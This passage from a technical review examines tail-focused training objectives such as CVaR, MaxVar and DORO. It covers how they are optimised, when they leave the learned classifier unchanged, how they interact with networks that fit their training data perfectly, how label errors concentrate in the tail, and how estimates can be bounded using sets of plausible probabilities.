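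They also tested a change in class frequencies by cutting the majority class to 10% of the training data in several small tasks and leaving the test data alone. With τ = 0.1, their method had the highest test accuracy. It was also the most accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, at every degree of imbalance they tried. Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results because it assumes that the learner can find the best model for any weighting of the cases, which nobody can promise for a neural network.

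A sampler relies on estimates of which cases are hard, but these go out of date as training changes the model. Wen and colleagues address this in work accepted at NeurIPS 2026. Their earlier experiments with robot controllers showed that robust training can do worse on the tail than average training, which they attribute partly to stale estimates of difficulty. A predictor that learns from the latest losses describes the model before its next update, and that update can change which of two tasks is harder. They instead train a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the losses after the next update from the latest pairs of tasks and losses.

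For robots, the method picks the tasks with the highest predicted loss. For language models, it picks problems that the model is expected to solve about half the time, because it learns most from these. The rule for language models is a teaching schedule, not a tail objective, so better results on them wouldn't show that weighting the tail helps.

### Sorting the whole data set

Mehta and colleagues keep the full ranking instead. At the start of each pass through the data, their method, LSVRG, ranks all cases by their loss and fixes each case's weight according to its rank. It then updates the model on one case at a time, which takes little computation, and corrects each update using a stored gradient for the whole data set. This works if the ranking stabilizes as the model approaches the best one.

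On four small regression tasks, the ranking of cases by loss settled for measures with smoothly changing weights, including MaxVar, and LSVRG converged much faster than training on batches of 64. For CVaR at τ = 0.5, LSVRG was no better than batch training, and the ranking was still changing after 64 passes. CVaR's weights drop from their full value to zero at one rank, so a case that crosses that rank abruptly changes the direction of the objective's gradient.

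They also fitted the last layer of an image classifier on 20,000 photographs from wildlife cameras. Compared with training on the average loss, CVaR lowered the losses beyond the 95th percentile but generally did worse elsewhere. MaxVar and another smooth measure generally did better throughout the range. So ease of training, as well as accuracy of estimation, is a reason to prefer a measure whose weights change gradually.

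Several learning methods turned out to be CVaR under other names. In 2016, Jun-ya Gotoh and Akiko Takeda showed this for the ν-support vector machine, which dates from 2000. In 2017, Yanbo Fan and colleagues proposed the average top-k loss, which is the mean of the k largest of n losses and therefore CVaR at τ = k/n. Curi and colleagues note that Fan's group used the same algorithm as Rockafellar and Uryasev and didn't mention the connection to CVaR. According to Levy and colleagues, a 2020 method that trains only on the highest losses in each batch is also essentially batch CVaR, and its inventors didn't make the connection either.

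### When the objective changes nothing

A developer can overcome all these difficulties and still end up with the same model. If a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the CVaR is simply its fundamental function at the error rate e:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau = \min\left(1, \frac{e}{\tau}\right)$$

| τ | Model with 5% errors | Model with 8% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
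| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.08 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under zero-one loss, the model with fewer errors scores better until both scores reach 1, when they tie. Any law-invariant coherent measure may tie two models but can't reverse their order, because its score is a function φ(e) of the error rate e that never falls as e rises.

Developers usually train classifiers on a smoother loss, such as the logarithmic loss, and CVaR does change the result then, but the change may not affect any decision. In the earlier disease example, where 10% of patients were sick, lowering τ raised the best forecast from 10% towards 50% but never past it, so somebody who predicts the more likely outcome would still call every patient healthy. In 2018, Weihua Hu and colleagues proved more generally that, for common classification losses, robust training over a broad class of reweightings ends with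 the classifier that suits the original training distribution.

The result assumes a model flexible enough to treat each kind of input separately, so a simple model that has to trade one person's accuracy against another's can still change its predictions. The result also doesn't apply when errors differ in size, as with house prices or drug doses, or to group averages, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Model G, for example, did better than model H on the average but worse under CVaR across groups at τ = 0.1.

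### Networks that fit everything

Group averages don't help if the network fits its training data perfectly, because every training loss is then zero, however the losses are combined. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed this problem in 2020 with large neural networks given group-wise robust training, which had almost no training loss on any group but did badly on new examples from some of them. Stronger regularisation, meaning a penalty on large parameters, or stopping training early prevented this perfect fit. Combining either one with the group objective raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

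The weights may not matter because of how training works. Suppose a linear model has more parameters than examples, starts with all parameters at zero, and trains on squared error. Each step adds a multiple of some example's inputs to the parameters, so the final parameters are always a combination of those inputs. Only one such combination fits every example exactly. Changing the weights of the examples affects how fast training reaches that combination, but the final parameters are the same.

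On the imbalanced photographs, Curi and colleagues' sampler did about as well as average training with the ResNet-18 network but much better with VGG16, which made more mistakes. They suggest that perfect fitting might explain this difference.

Later work has weakened the case for the group objective. Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found in 2022 that balancing the data, so that every group or class counts equally, matched more complex methods on the standard benchmarks for worst-group accuracy. But a developer without group labels can't balance groups, and balancing classes won't help if the people the model serves badly are spread across all the classes.

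Another response is to train the model in the ordinary way and apply the tail measure only afterwards, which also keeps the forecasts accurate. Löhr and colleagues do this with an image classifier, choosing the CVaR threshold on data the network hasn't seen, where the losses aren't zero.

### Errors in the tail

The cases with the highest losses may also be mistakes in the data. If 2% of the labels are wrong and those cases have the highest losses, they get 2% of the weight in the average loss, but 40% of the weight in the tail average at τ = 0.05 and all of it at τ = 0.02.

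In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases with the average loss, with CVaR and with a chi-squared ball, and measured accuracy overall and for the worst-served of four groups: white, non-white, male and female. The networks trained with CVaR and the chi-squared ball were less accurate than the one trained with the average loss, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their training losses fell steadily, so the optimisation was working.

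The researchers then removed the 200 cases with the highest loss under average training, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 cases. On the remaining 4,049, the robust objectives were accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of these labels at random, performance fell slightly under average training and badly under the robust objectives.

The experiment with flipped labels is good evidence that label errors harm tail objectives. The experiment that removed data is weaker evidence, because it removed the fifth of the data with the highest loss under average-loss training, whether or not the labels were wrong.

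Their remedy, DORO, drops the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies the robust objective to the rest. They report that this improved accuracy and stability on COMPAS, on photographs of faces and on online comments. In the ten-person example, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, DORO drops person 10 under both models. The CVaR of the other nine is 1.56 for model A and 3.0 for model B, so A now ranks better than B. This is the right correction if person 10's loss of 10 was a recording error, but if the loss was real, DORO has excluded the one person the tail objective was supposed to protect.

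DORO discards the share ε of examples with the largest losses and gives weight only to smaller losses. This violates Acerbi's condition for coherence, which is that a larger loss never gets less weight than a smaller one. If a minority makes up a fifth of the data, discarding a tenth of the data could remove up to half of that minority. The developer has to choose ε without knowing what share of the labels is wrong, but Zhai and colleagues' theory requires ε to be at least that share.

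*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds DORO's kind of trimming to a Bayesian method that is less extreme than worst-case training but still gives too much weight to outliers. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises DORO's algorithm for having no guarantee of converging. It also shows that the algorithm can fail at the much simpler task of estimating a mean when some of the data points are corrupted.

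*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* offers an estimator with a guarantee. It splits the data into blocks, cuts off extreme losses, computes the objective in each block and takes the median, so a few corrupted cases can spoil only a few blocks. If a share ε of the data is corrupt, the remaining error includes a term of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\varepsilon^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

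which doesn't shrink as the sample grows. With finite variance and 1% corruption, it is 0.1/τ in units that depend on the size of the losses, so it is ten times as large at τ = 0.1 as for the average. The estimator is also impractical for models with many parameters, because it requires searching over a fine grid of candidates.

### Sets of plausible probabilities

The method of Löhr and colleagues, published in October 2026, deals with a different doubt, which is whether the data contain enough evidence about a case. For each new case, it finds similar training examples, counts how many belong to each class, and keeps every set of class probabilities that fits those counts reasonably well. Suppose 10% of the similar patients had a disease, and the developer keeps any probability that makes the counts at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting probability does. The range is then under 1%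 to 37% with ten similar patients, and 8% to 12% with a thousand.

The benefit appears in a simulation where a car can take a short route through three hazardous areas or a longer safe one. The short route is better on average but ends in a crash 27% of the time. When the data contained few trips through the hazards and no crashes, a planner that used CVaR with the single best estimate put the chance of a crash at zero and took the short route. A planner that used the worst probability in the range of estimates never crashed, no matter how few trips the data contained.

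On images of tissue samples, the method's CVaR was as low as or lower than that of the methods it was compared with, including the sampler of Curi and colleagues, at τ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. Its average performance was slightly worse on clean images and better on badly distorted ones. The distortions affected only the images, not the labels. Because the method treats training labels as evidence, ten similar patients with the same wrong label would lead it to make a wrong prediction with high confidence.

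A reviewer can sometimes distinguish a wrong label from a person the model serves badly, even when this is impossible from the losses alone. The tail is often small enough to check by hand. With 10,000 cases and τ = 0.01, only 100 labels need checking, although the list changes as the model does. A doctor who reviews those records can correct the wrong labels and leave the difficult cases in the data.
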